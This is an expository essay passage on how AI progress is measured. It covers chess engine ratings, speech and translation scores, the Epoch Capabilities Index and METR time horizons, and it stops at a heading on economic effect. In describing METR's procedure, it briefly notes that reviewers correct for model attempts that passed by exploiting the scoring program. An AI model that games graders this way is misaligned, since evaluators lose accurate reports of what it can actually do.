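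Elo lists can differ in their zero point, which would be easy to correct for, but also in the size of their unit. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a LessWrong post by hippke, compares two measurements of the gap between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. The gap was 631 points when Stockfish's developers played the versions against each other, but 379 on a CCRL list, where each version plays many different programs. So Elo is close to an interval scale only within one pool and one set of playing conditions. Accordingly, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) links to separate lists for slow games, fast games and variants.

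### Chess programs from 1984 to 2026

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has one of the most carefully made long series of chess program ratings. It plays programs against each other on standard machines at tournament speed and calculates ratings from thousands of games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* takes the top-rated program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and assumes a linear trend. It finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The 2008 jump, equal to four years of progress, stands out only because the rest of the series is so regular.

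*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) had already traced that jump to two causes. In 2008 the Swedish testers moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which raised the average program on the list by 120 points. In the same update a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. It also jumped ahead on two other lists whose testers had not changed their machines. The jump took one year and ended four years ahead of the earlier trend of about 50 points a year, so it was a rise of about 250 points. The new computers account for about half of that and Rybka for the rest.

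Some other changes in the listed ratings come from the raters, even though the task stays the same. In early 2012, every top program on one list lost about 200 points at once. Software doesn't get weaker with age, and Grace concludes that the testers had probably changed their method.

The Swedish series, as AI Impacts used it, stops about when neural networks entered top-level chess. Giraffe, a deep learning program that Matthew Lai built at Imperial College London in 2015, had a rating of only 2412, about the level of programs from the late 1990s, so it doesn't appear in a chart of the best rating each year. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish in a match, but DeepMind never released the program and the public lists have no rating for it.

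The change that the lists can measure came in August 2020. Until then Stockfish, like Deep Blue, had searched through positions and evaluated them with a formula that experts had written and tuned by hand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a small neural network that could evaluate positions instead, trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. The program kept the same search and still ran on ordinary processors. A tournament report, *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19*, calls this a radical change to the architecture of the event's most successful champion.

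The first estimates of how much Stockfish gained from its neural network agree fairly well. Copeland reported about 100 Elo points in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, although the new version examined only half as many positions a second. A thousand-game test discussed by forum members in *SPCC* gave 112 points, and one member guessed that the hand-written version would need about three years to catch up. Doggers reported 130 points for the finished release in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. At 50 points a year, that is 2.6 years of progress, minus the months since the previous release. By AI Impacts' method, adding a neural network to the strongest chess program was therefore a smaller jump than the hardware change and Rybka in 2008.

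The gain is hard to find on the Swedish list. The leader was Stockfish 10 at 3529 in December 2019 (SSDF, 2019) and Stockfish 11 at 3558 in July 2020, just before the change (SSDF, 2020). By December 2022 the leader was Leela Chess Zero, an open program that works along AlphaZero's lines, at 3575, with two neural versions of Stockfish one point behind. The top rating had risen 17 points in more than two years, which is less than the list's error margins of 30 or 40 points. The developers' matches exaggerate the gap because they put a new version against its own predecessor, while the Swedish testers use a mixed field. The recalculation of older ratings may also hide some of the gain. Either way, the longest-running list shows a slowdown where chess experts saw the end of an era.

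Measured progress since then also depends on the rating list. Stockfish's developers put version 14, released in 2021, at least 400 points above the 2016 version, or about 80 points a year. On Pohl's list, Stockfish gained 94 points between June 2023 and September 2026, or about 30 a year.

Despite these qualifications, chess allows a direct comparison, without the unit conversion that the count of operations required. Stockfish 11 judged positions with hand-written knowledge and Stockfish 12 with a trained network, and the two played each other on the same processors under the same rules. By August 2023, when the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that copies Stockfish's documentation. The comparison covers only how the program judges positions, though, and Stockfish still searches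 a tree of moves, as chess programs did in the 1950s.

### How much of the gain came from hardware

Thompson and colleagues come close to saying that faster computers produced nearly all the progress in chess. If that were true, ratings would add little to a chart of computation. Among programs from 1957 to 2019, they found an average gain of 37.6 Elo points a year, while the computing power the programs used grew by 38% a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more points. Variation in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

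The 242 points per tenfold increase fit older evidence. In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other, varying only how many moves ahead they looked. Each extra move added about 200 points up to a rating of 2000, and less above that. Grace cites an estimate that looking one more move ahead takes about six times the speed. At 200 points per move, that is about 257 points per tenfold increase in speed.

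The 88% is harder to accept because computing power, ratings and software quality all rose over the same six decades. A regression with computing power as its only explanatory variable will attribute to computing power any gains from software that improved at the same pace. The ratings also come from two different pools, with those up to 2006 based on matches against people and the later ones on a championship between programs.

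A cleaner method is to run an old program on a new computer, as hippke did with Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s rated 2415 on a 1994 Pentium. On a rented modern server with about 200 times the computing power, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drawing 18 and losing the rest. From that score, hippke estimated that Rebel was 941 points weaker than Stockfish, give or take 63, which put its new rating at 2689. The modern hardware therefore accounted for 274 of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the old machine and Stockfish on the new one. In a shorter comparison, of Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13, hardware accounted for a larger share of the gap.

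| Source | Period | Method | Share from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | Regression on historical programs | 88% |
| Grace | About 1970–2013 | Rough estimates from rating lists | About half |
| hippke | 2013–2021 | Old Stockfish with 8 times the computing power | 30–50% |
| hippke | 1994–2020 | Rebel 6 on a modern server | 23% |

The two experiments' results differ partly because an old program can't make full use of a new machine. Rebel gained about 120 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, half what the regression predicts. hippke concludes that no fixed percentage is a good answer for hardware's share. Returns to computation diminish, so that share falls as the time gap widens, from about half over ten years to under a quarter over 25.

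The result can also depend on whether the test uses old or new hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, another post on the subject, proposes two matches. The first runs the old program on old hardware and measures how little computation the new program needs to match it. The second runs the new program on new hardware and measures how much extra computation the old program needs. In the post's invented example, the new program needs only 1% of the old machine's computation, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's. The two tests nearly agree for programs eight years apart. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the computation to match Stockfish 13, and Stockfish 13 could match Stockfish 3 with about a thirtieth of the computation. One should not expect the same agreement over longer gaps.

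The chess record is therefore not a simple copy of the computation record. The ratings are still valid, because they measure how well programs play, regardless of how much hardware and software each contributed.

Grace also looked for this pattern in five domains besides games: Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle), factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. Across all six, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, and progress was mostly smooth on a scale of years. She calls her study a collection of first glances and warns that tasks people measure probably improve faster than others.

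Her logic puzzles show how much measured progress can depend on the exact task. Solving one means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a formula, and this task has been the same for every solver since the 1990s. The solvers of 1994 could not solve one of the puzzles in 3,000 seconds, but a 1996 solver finished it in a fifth of a second. The best solvers of 2001 still could not solve another. A researcher would have recorded an enormous leap or no progress at all, depending on which of the two puzzles served as the unchanging task.

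### Speech and translation

Speech recognition has a simple score, the word error rate. A person transcribes the speech, and the tester counts the words the program got wrong, left out or added, then divides the total by the number of words spoken. One error of each kind in a ten-word sentence gives a rate of 30%.

Early speech recognisers relied on rules about sounds and grammar that their builders wrote by hand. In the 1980s, statistical systems took over, which learned the likely sequences of sounds and words from recordings. Comparable results begin only around then, with evaluations by the American standards agency NIST, so they cover the move from statistics to neural networks but not the earlier one from rules to statistics. NIST plotted each kind of speech separately, because a news reader is much easier to transcribe than two friends on the telephone.

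The statistical systems improved as their training data grew. In two studies of broadcast news that Grace cites, the error rate fell by about the same amount each time the training data grew by a given factor. Extrapolations suggested that perfect transcription would require between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings. On conversational speech, error rates were levelling off well above 10%. Then in 2011 researchers put a deep network inside the standard statistical model, and error rates began to fall again. By 2016 a Microsoft system had an error rate of 6.3% on a set of telephone conversations that NIST had assembled in 2000. Because the test set was the same before and after, easier recordings can't explain this clear change in the trend.

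Machine translation went through the same three stages, from hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules to statistics and then, in 2016, to neural networks at Google. The usual score, BLEU, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how many of a translation's words and short phrases also occur in a professional translator's version. A good translation that uses different words therefore scores badly. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a collection of AI results for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, notes that Google used human judges to decide whether its systems had improved, which is more reliable but expensive and hard to repeat.

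The test texts change as well. The best score for Arabic to English in NIST's evaluations fell from 0.48 in 2008 to about 0.4 in 2012, though translation from Arabic probably did not get worse. For English to German, Eckersley and Nasser draw separate curves for the 2014 and 2015 test texts. NIST partly addressed the problem by comparing its 2008 and 2009 results only for groups that took part in both years, and most of those groups had improved.

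Whether neural networks changed the trend in translation depends on whether one uses automatic scores or human ratings. Google's neural system scored 0.404 from English to French and 0.263 from English to German, within the range that statistical systems had already reached on other texts by 2012. Human judges rated its output far above that of the system it replaced. Human ratings are the better guide because people read the translations, but the ratings start too late and cover too few systems to form a historical series.

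The rule-based era left very few results to compare with later ones. Researchers wrote programs to work out the grammar of sentences from the 1950s on, but Grace found no tests of them on real text before 1989. FRUMP, a 1979 program with no statistics or machine learning, is a rare exception. It pulled facts out of newspaper stories about subjects such as earthquakes. One researcher she quotes recalled that it got about 40% of the facts right, and that systems 35 years later scored in the mid-60s. He added that the figures are not comparable, because FRUMP was a demonstration and was never run on the later tests.

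Deep learning also changed different tasks in different years: speech recognition in 2011, image recognition in 2012, translation in 2016 and Stockfish in 2020. Someone who tracked AI through only one of them could misdate the transition by nine years, and could think it was either a sharp break or barely noticeable.

### What one task leaves out

The founders of AI studied chess as a way to make progress on more important problems. AI Impacts quotes Claude Shannon, who wrote in 1949 that computer chess had no practical importance but might serve as a wedge for attacking more significant problems. If playing chess well required general intelligence, a chess rating would measure it, and this one task would be enough to track AI progress.

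Playing chess well turned out not to require general intelligence. Stockfish has improved enormously and still does nothing except play chess. Part of its strength can even come from looking up answers in databases of solved endgames, which list the right result for every position with up to seven pieces. hippke estimates that these databases add about 50 rating points, equal to a year of progress at the historical rate, but they are of no use for anything else. Eckersley and Nasser recognized this limit in their own collection of tasks. They included the task of solving all the others with a single system, and in 2017 they marked it as unsolved.

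Other tasks behave only loosely like chess, which weakens the defense that chess is useful as a sample of them. Thompson and colleagues studied chess and four other areas, including weather prediction and protein folding, and found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, depending on the area. Results on a single task reliably measure progress on that task, but judging how typical it is requires results from others.

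A more technical problem is that some measures have ceilings. An error rate can't fall below zero, so improvement in percentage points has to shrink as systems get good, even if each remaining point matters more. Grace argues that one more point of accuracy in translation probably adds much more usefulness at 90% than at 30%. Elo ratings have no upper limit in theory, but in practice chess limits them, because two players who make no serious mistakes will draw. Stockfish 19 drew 63% of its 39,000 games on Pohl's list, even though he picks openings meant to prevent draws.

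Suppose a new version wins 10% of its games against the old one, loses 5% and draws 85%. Its score is 52.5%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of 17 points. Without the draws, it has won two games for every one it lost, which gives a lead of 120 points. Some testers rate programs this way, and one argues in the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* that it keeps gains from shrinking when programs have more time to think. Recent chess progress may therefore look slow on the usual scale because the game leaves less room for improvement. We can't tell from the results alone which scale is right.

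The last objection is that people stop treating a task as a serious test once machines have mastered it. Before 1997, many people took a win over the world chess champion as a test of machine intelligence. Deep Blue passed it that year. The same year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go, and Go became the main test until a program won at that too. By 2017, Eckersley and Nasser could describe abstract board games as largely solved. Researchers who think this is unfair say that critics keep moving the goalposts.

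In 1950, nobody knew whether a program could play chess well without general intelligence, and the only way to find out was to build one that did. Deep Blue won by searching positions, which showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence, so people were right to think less of it afterwards. The old ratings are still a correct record of how well programs played chess, but people can now infer less from them about the rest of AI. The same may happen to any task chosen today, and nobody can know beforehand whether it will.

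## The case for a scale of general ability

A system's chess rating is little evidence of its ability at anything except chess. One response is to test systems on many different tasks and look for what the results have in common. Psychologists have done this with people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He explained the pattern by a single ability, the general factor, which affects performance on every mental test to some degree. If AI systems that do well on one task also tend to do well on others, one number per system could summarize most of its results, and the increase in that number from older to newer systems would measure progress.

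A plain average of test scores wouldn't work, because different systems take different tests. An early language model may have taken only tests that every current model passes, and a current model only tests that the early one would have failed. Scoring 80% on easy questions may reflect less ability than scoring 30% on hard ones.

### How item response theory works

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Its basic formula is

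score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale, and a system whose ability equals a test's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope, a, sets how quickly the score rises as ability passes that point.

The Elo formula for chess has the same shape, with a slope of about 0.0058 per rating point. Item response theory in effect treats each test as an opponent with its own rating, much as chess websites rate puzzles.

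Epoch AI uses this formula for its index of AI capabilities. Its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 has an expected score on WeirdML of 1/(1 + exp(−0.08 × 4.6)), or 59%.

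| Ability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models with ability close to 145 better than WeirdML does, but it works over a narrower range. A model's ability must rise by about 13 points for its score to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and by about 35 points on WeirdML. A benchmark barely separates models whose ability is far above or below its difficulty, because they all score near 100% or near zero.

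In practice, both abilities and difficulties have to be estimated from the scores. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1 and the old test has a difficulty of 120. An old model took only the old test and scored 27%, which puts its ability at 110. A later model scored 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one. Its score on the old test puts its ability at 130, so the new test's difficulty must be 140. A recent model took only the new test and scored 73%, so its ability is 150. The recent model is therefore 40 points above the old one, although they never took the same test.

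Linking places two sets of results on one scale through shared tests or shared test-takers. For example, a model that took both an old test and a new one can link their results. Without that model, one could add any constant to both the new test's difficulty and the ability of a recent model that took only the new test, and fit the scores equally well. Such a scale therefore can't cross a gap in the record that no shared test or system spans.

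### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 179 language models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The benchmarks ranged from WinoGrande, an old test of common sense on which recent models would all do well, to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which GPT-2 would have scored zero. The study excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks so that the remaining models would link the benchmarks firmly. Software then adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

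Epoch AI keeps an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The choice is arbitrary, like putting the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. The index starts with models from 2023, and the first record on it belongs to GPT-4. These are some of the records in Epoch AI's data:

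| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The formula can convert the 36-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which means little by itself, back into test scores. The gap corresponds to a rise in expected score from 18% to 80% on WeirdML, and from 2% to 97% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. Progress over those three years would have looked much more dramatic to someone who followed only ARC-AGI than to someone who followed only WeirdML, and the index removes that difference.

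Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If so, it is an interval scale and can show whether progress has sped up. However, the equal spacing comes from Epoch's choice of formula rather than from the test scores. One could stretch the upper half of the scale, adjust the curves that relate it to benchmark scores, and fit the same scores equally well. With Epoch's curves, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale. This is a sensible convention, similar to the one used in chess ratings.

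The index doesn't reach far back even within deep learning. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model, and few models from before 2023 have scores on the benchmarks it uses. Epoch AI's historical analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, required only three scores for early models. It still found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020, so it started the series in December 2021. The early estimates can also be very imprecise. OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, was estimated at 50, with an interval from 10 to 119, which extends above the estimate for GPT-3.5.

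A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* thought it was a mistake to leave out older models. The current benchmarks will eventually become too easy, and the index will have to move to new ones. Extending it back to benchmarks that models have already mastered would be a good way to show that it can make that move. For language models this is mainly a matter of effort, since anyone can still download GPT-2 and run it on old tests. A symbolic program like MYCIN couldn't be added this way, because it can't read the questions in any of these benchmarks.

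### How good is the evidence for a general factor?

The formula gives every model a single ability number even if no general ability exists, so we need to check how well that number predicts a model's scores on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. This is good for a single number, given that the benchmarks include programming, mathematics, science questions and picture puzzles.

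The prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham, whose analysis Ho and colleagues cite, looked for the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models and found two. One was close to the index's measure of general ability. He called the other "Claudiness", meaning good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

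Improvement over time could explain most of the correlation. Spearman compared children at the same school, whereas the sample for the index includes models released several years apart. Over that time, developers improved nearly everything at once, with more computation, more data and better training. Scores on almost any two tests would then rise together, even if they depended on unrelated skills. The index could still measure progress, since it needs only that the abilities keep growing together, for whatever reason. But a correlation produced this way gives little reason to expect the same pattern in systems built differently.

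The pattern breaks down outside language models. Many people solve the ARC-AGI puzzles easily but can't answer graduate-level science questions, whereas many models have answered the questions but struggled with the puzzles. This supports using profiles of separate abilities. The chess engine Stockfish would get no score, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain.

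Still, the scale can help show whether performance, measured independently, follows computation, which the computation series left open. Ho and colleagues estimated abilities without using information about training compute, and they found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of that compute. From three families of Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, they estimated that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units on their original scale. That is a bit more than a third of the distance from GPT-4, at 1.60, to GPT-5, at 2.65. With compute held fixed, better methods added about 0.3 units a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year.

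The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending on the Llama family. The calculation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, the same assumption that made effective compute so unreliable.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A long series on an interval scale lets researchers look for changes in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the ability of the best models over time, with the meeting point estimated from the data. The lines met in April 2024. The best models' ability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 units a year afterwards.

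Epoch AI repeated the exercise on the index with data up to December 2025 and found that progress sped up in the same month, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90% intervals run from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size of the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. They are this wide because the fit rests on only 17 record-setting models.

When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with perfectly steady progress, it wrongly found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The speed-up in the real data was 1.95-fold, just short of the doubling they required for a detection.

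The case is better now because there is a plausible cause and more data. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI now estimates their trend on the index at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

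The index record both jumped and began to rise faster, but the jump was small. The record went from 130 in June 2024 to 136.6 with o1-mini in September. By AI Impacts' formula, o1-mini was about half a year ahead of a trend of 8 points a year, or two years ahead of the earlier trend of 3 points a year, based on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both figures are far below the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. Almost all of the progress since then comes from the faster rate.

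It is less clear what sped up. The three measures that accelerated lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers have set out to train models on them by reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. WeirdML allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. A burst of progress in checkable tasks would raise both the index and the time horizon, which is one of the three measures that accelerated. The time horizon's acceleration is therefore less of an independent confirmation than its quite different unit makes it appear.

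### How a time horizon works

Index points have no meaning outside the index. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, measures ability in human working time instead. A system's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would take to do a task that the system has an even chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which starts with a collection of well-specified tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each one. If three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes and a fourth fails, the task counts as one hour long.

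METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model, with software that lets it use tools and carry out many steps in a row. The model makes six attempts at each task. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting the scoring program, and correct the results.

A logistic curve then predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. It resembles the curve in item response theory, but the difficulty of each task comes from the human times instead of the models' scores. Suppose a model's curve crosses 50% at one hour and has a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, so the model's chance on it is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%. On a four-hour task it is 23%. The model's 50% horizon is one hour, and its 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is about 12 minutes.

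The method can measure models as old as GPT-2 because it includes tasks that take a person only seconds. The values below for years before 2023 come from METR's original data, as Epoch AI lists them. The later values come from the larger set of tasks that METR adopted in January 2026, and they are approximate because METR corrected an error in its fitting method in March 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
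|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |

The horizon doubled about thirteen times in six years. It is measured on a ratio scale, but a system that can do tasks five times as long isn't necessarily five times as capable. Whether progress looks steady depends on whether one plots minutes or doublings. The series has always accelerated in minutes, but it was close to a straight line in doublings until about 2024.

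The doubling time depends on the period and also on the tasks:

| Period | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the original values before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision changed the measured speed of progress, though the models were the same. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend line got steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Most of the changes were within the margins of error, but the drop in doubling time from 165 days to 131 matters for forecasts a few years ahead.

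The time horizon and the capabilities scale agree well. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that had both measures to fit a formula that converts ability into a horizon. On the remaining models, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. The formula gives a horizon of a little under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2.3 hours at the time and rose to 3.6 hours with the revised tasks.

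In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The set has too few long tasks that the best models fail. Of the 228 tasks in the January revision, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Measuring beyond 16 hours reliably would require writing tasks that take weeks and paying several professionals to do each one so that it is timed properly.

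### Is human time a good unit of difficulty?

Some tasks take people a long time because they are hard, others because there is a lot to do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems take a thousand hours, but a program that can solve one can solve them all. METR would count them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It wants tasks that form a coherent whole and don't easily split into independent pieces, such as fixing a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault. This answers the objection for repetitive work, but it doesn't show that a coherent eight-hour task is harder than a one-hour task in the way that matters for a machine. The only evidence for that is that models succeed less often on the longer tasks.

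How long a task takes also depends on who does it. A programmer who knows a project well may fix in ten minutes what takes a newcomer two hours. The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, but like the models, they were new to the tasks. METR acknowledges that this probably makes its times too long for an expert in a familiar job, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Leaving out failed attempts could make the times too short, because if slower people tend to give up, the average for the hardest tasks covers mostly the fast ones.

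Even a correct horizon provides little evidence about how AI would perform in ordinary jobs. Most work involves other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when their work is scored as a whole rather than by automatic checks. It also found that horizons in other domains had grown exponentially, but from different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A claim that AI has a horizon of five hours is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task.

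Others object that an even chance of success is a low standard, since few employers would accept it. METR also reports 80% horizons, which have grown at a very similar rate to the 50% horizons. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. The 50% figure is also an average across tasks on which a model's reliability varies widely. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest.

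This mixture becomes extreme when a symbolic program can do only one thing, a calculation that would take a person years. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent years calculating π by hand to 707 decimal places. In 1949 ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, calculated more than 2,000 places in about 70 hours. METR's rule about repetitive work would exclude a table of a million multiplications, but it doesn't clearly exclude calculating π, because many of the steps build on earlier ones. If calculating π is a legitimate task, ENIAC's time horizon on it was years, far longer than METR can measure for any current model.

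ENIAC would fail all of METR's tasks and have a horizon of about zero. Adding calculations to the tasks would not give it an intermediate horizon. Suppose that calculations make up 40% of the tasks at every length. A perfect calculator then succeeds 40% of the time, however long the task, so its success curve is flat and never reaches 50%, and its horizon is zero. Raising the share of calculations to 60% moves the flat curve above 50% and makes the horizon infinite, so the result depends on the tester's mixture of tasks.

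Language models have meaningful horizons because their success rate falls fairly smoothly as tasks get longer. This pattern was observed in these models on these tasks, and the calculator shows that it doesn't hold for every program. Much of symbolic AI is closer to the calculator. MYCIN worked through cases that would take a specialist some time to assess, but it couldn't do even a ten-second task that wasn't about infections.

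### Scales that could reach further back

Other scales of general ability don't depend on current benchmarks, so in principle they could cover programs of any age. The most ambitious comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is any situation that a computer could simulate, in which a system receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The measure adds up how well the system does in all of them:

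intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth.

The definition doesn't mention people, rules or neural networks, so it can apply to systems from both eras. But no general procedure can calculate K, and nobody can run a system in infinitely many environments. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation that generates random short programs, uses them as environments and averages a system's rewards. It works for comparing simple learning programs, but the results depend on the programming language, because the language determines which environments have short descriptions.

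The measure would also give little information about most of the systems in this history. The rules of chess take far more than 20 bits to write down, so Deep Blue's skill would have negligible weight. The Logic Theorist accepts only logical expressions, so it would earn nothing in other environments. The measure rewards quick learning in unfamiliar situations, which hardly any symbolic program attempted.

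*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes another approach and ranks systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The paper separately classifies each system as narrow or general.

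This scheme puts both eras in one table. SHRDLU, a symbolic program from around 1970 that followed English instructions about toy blocks, has the lowest AI level, "emerging", in the narrow column. Deep Blue is rated "virtuoso" and Stockfish "superhuman" in the same column, while ChatGPT is "emerging" in the general column. The levels are ordinal, so they can't measure the rate of progress. They are also ranked only within each column, so the table doesn't show whether going from Deep Blue to ChatGPT was a step up. A single measure would need a way to compare levels across the columns.

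*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives AI systems a single score for general ability. The score combines ten broad abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, memory and vision, which are drawn from a theory of human intelligence and weighted at 10% each. A system that matched a well-educated adult on all ten would score 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

One point on this scale need not be as hard to gain as another, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 had covered 57% of the distance. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. That ability counts for 10% because the scale weights ten abilities equally, but it could turn out to be most of the remaining work or a small part of it. A perfect calculator would earn only part of the 10% for mathematics, so nearly all systems from the symbolic era would score within the bottom few points.

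Robin Hanson, the economist who objected to Moravec's choice of examples, asked experienced AI researchers over several years how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. In a 2012 blog post he reported that the typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years in total.

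Hanson's question needs no benchmark or running program, and someone could have asked it in 1970. It also lets people who know a field draw on everything they have seen there, including progress that no test recorded. But an answer of 5% requires knowing how far away the goal is, which nobody knew. Most answers came before deep learning had spread, and some stalled fields, such as speech recognition, then began to improve again. Either progress in such fields suddenly became much faster, or they had been closer to the goal than their researchers believed. The survey can't be used to tell which happened, because a researcher who misjudges the distance to the goal will also misjudge the share already covered.

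## The case for economic effect

Economic effect, the fourth candidate, measures what happens when people put a system to work, whereas benchmark scores and time horizons measure performance on tasks chosen by a tester. If a program saves a company a million dollars, the saving counts the same whether the program follows hand-written rules or has a billion trained weights, so nobody has to decide whether the two have the same kind of ability. This measure also avoids the main complaint about chess, because a program that is superb at something nobody needs will earn very little.

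### Christiano's test

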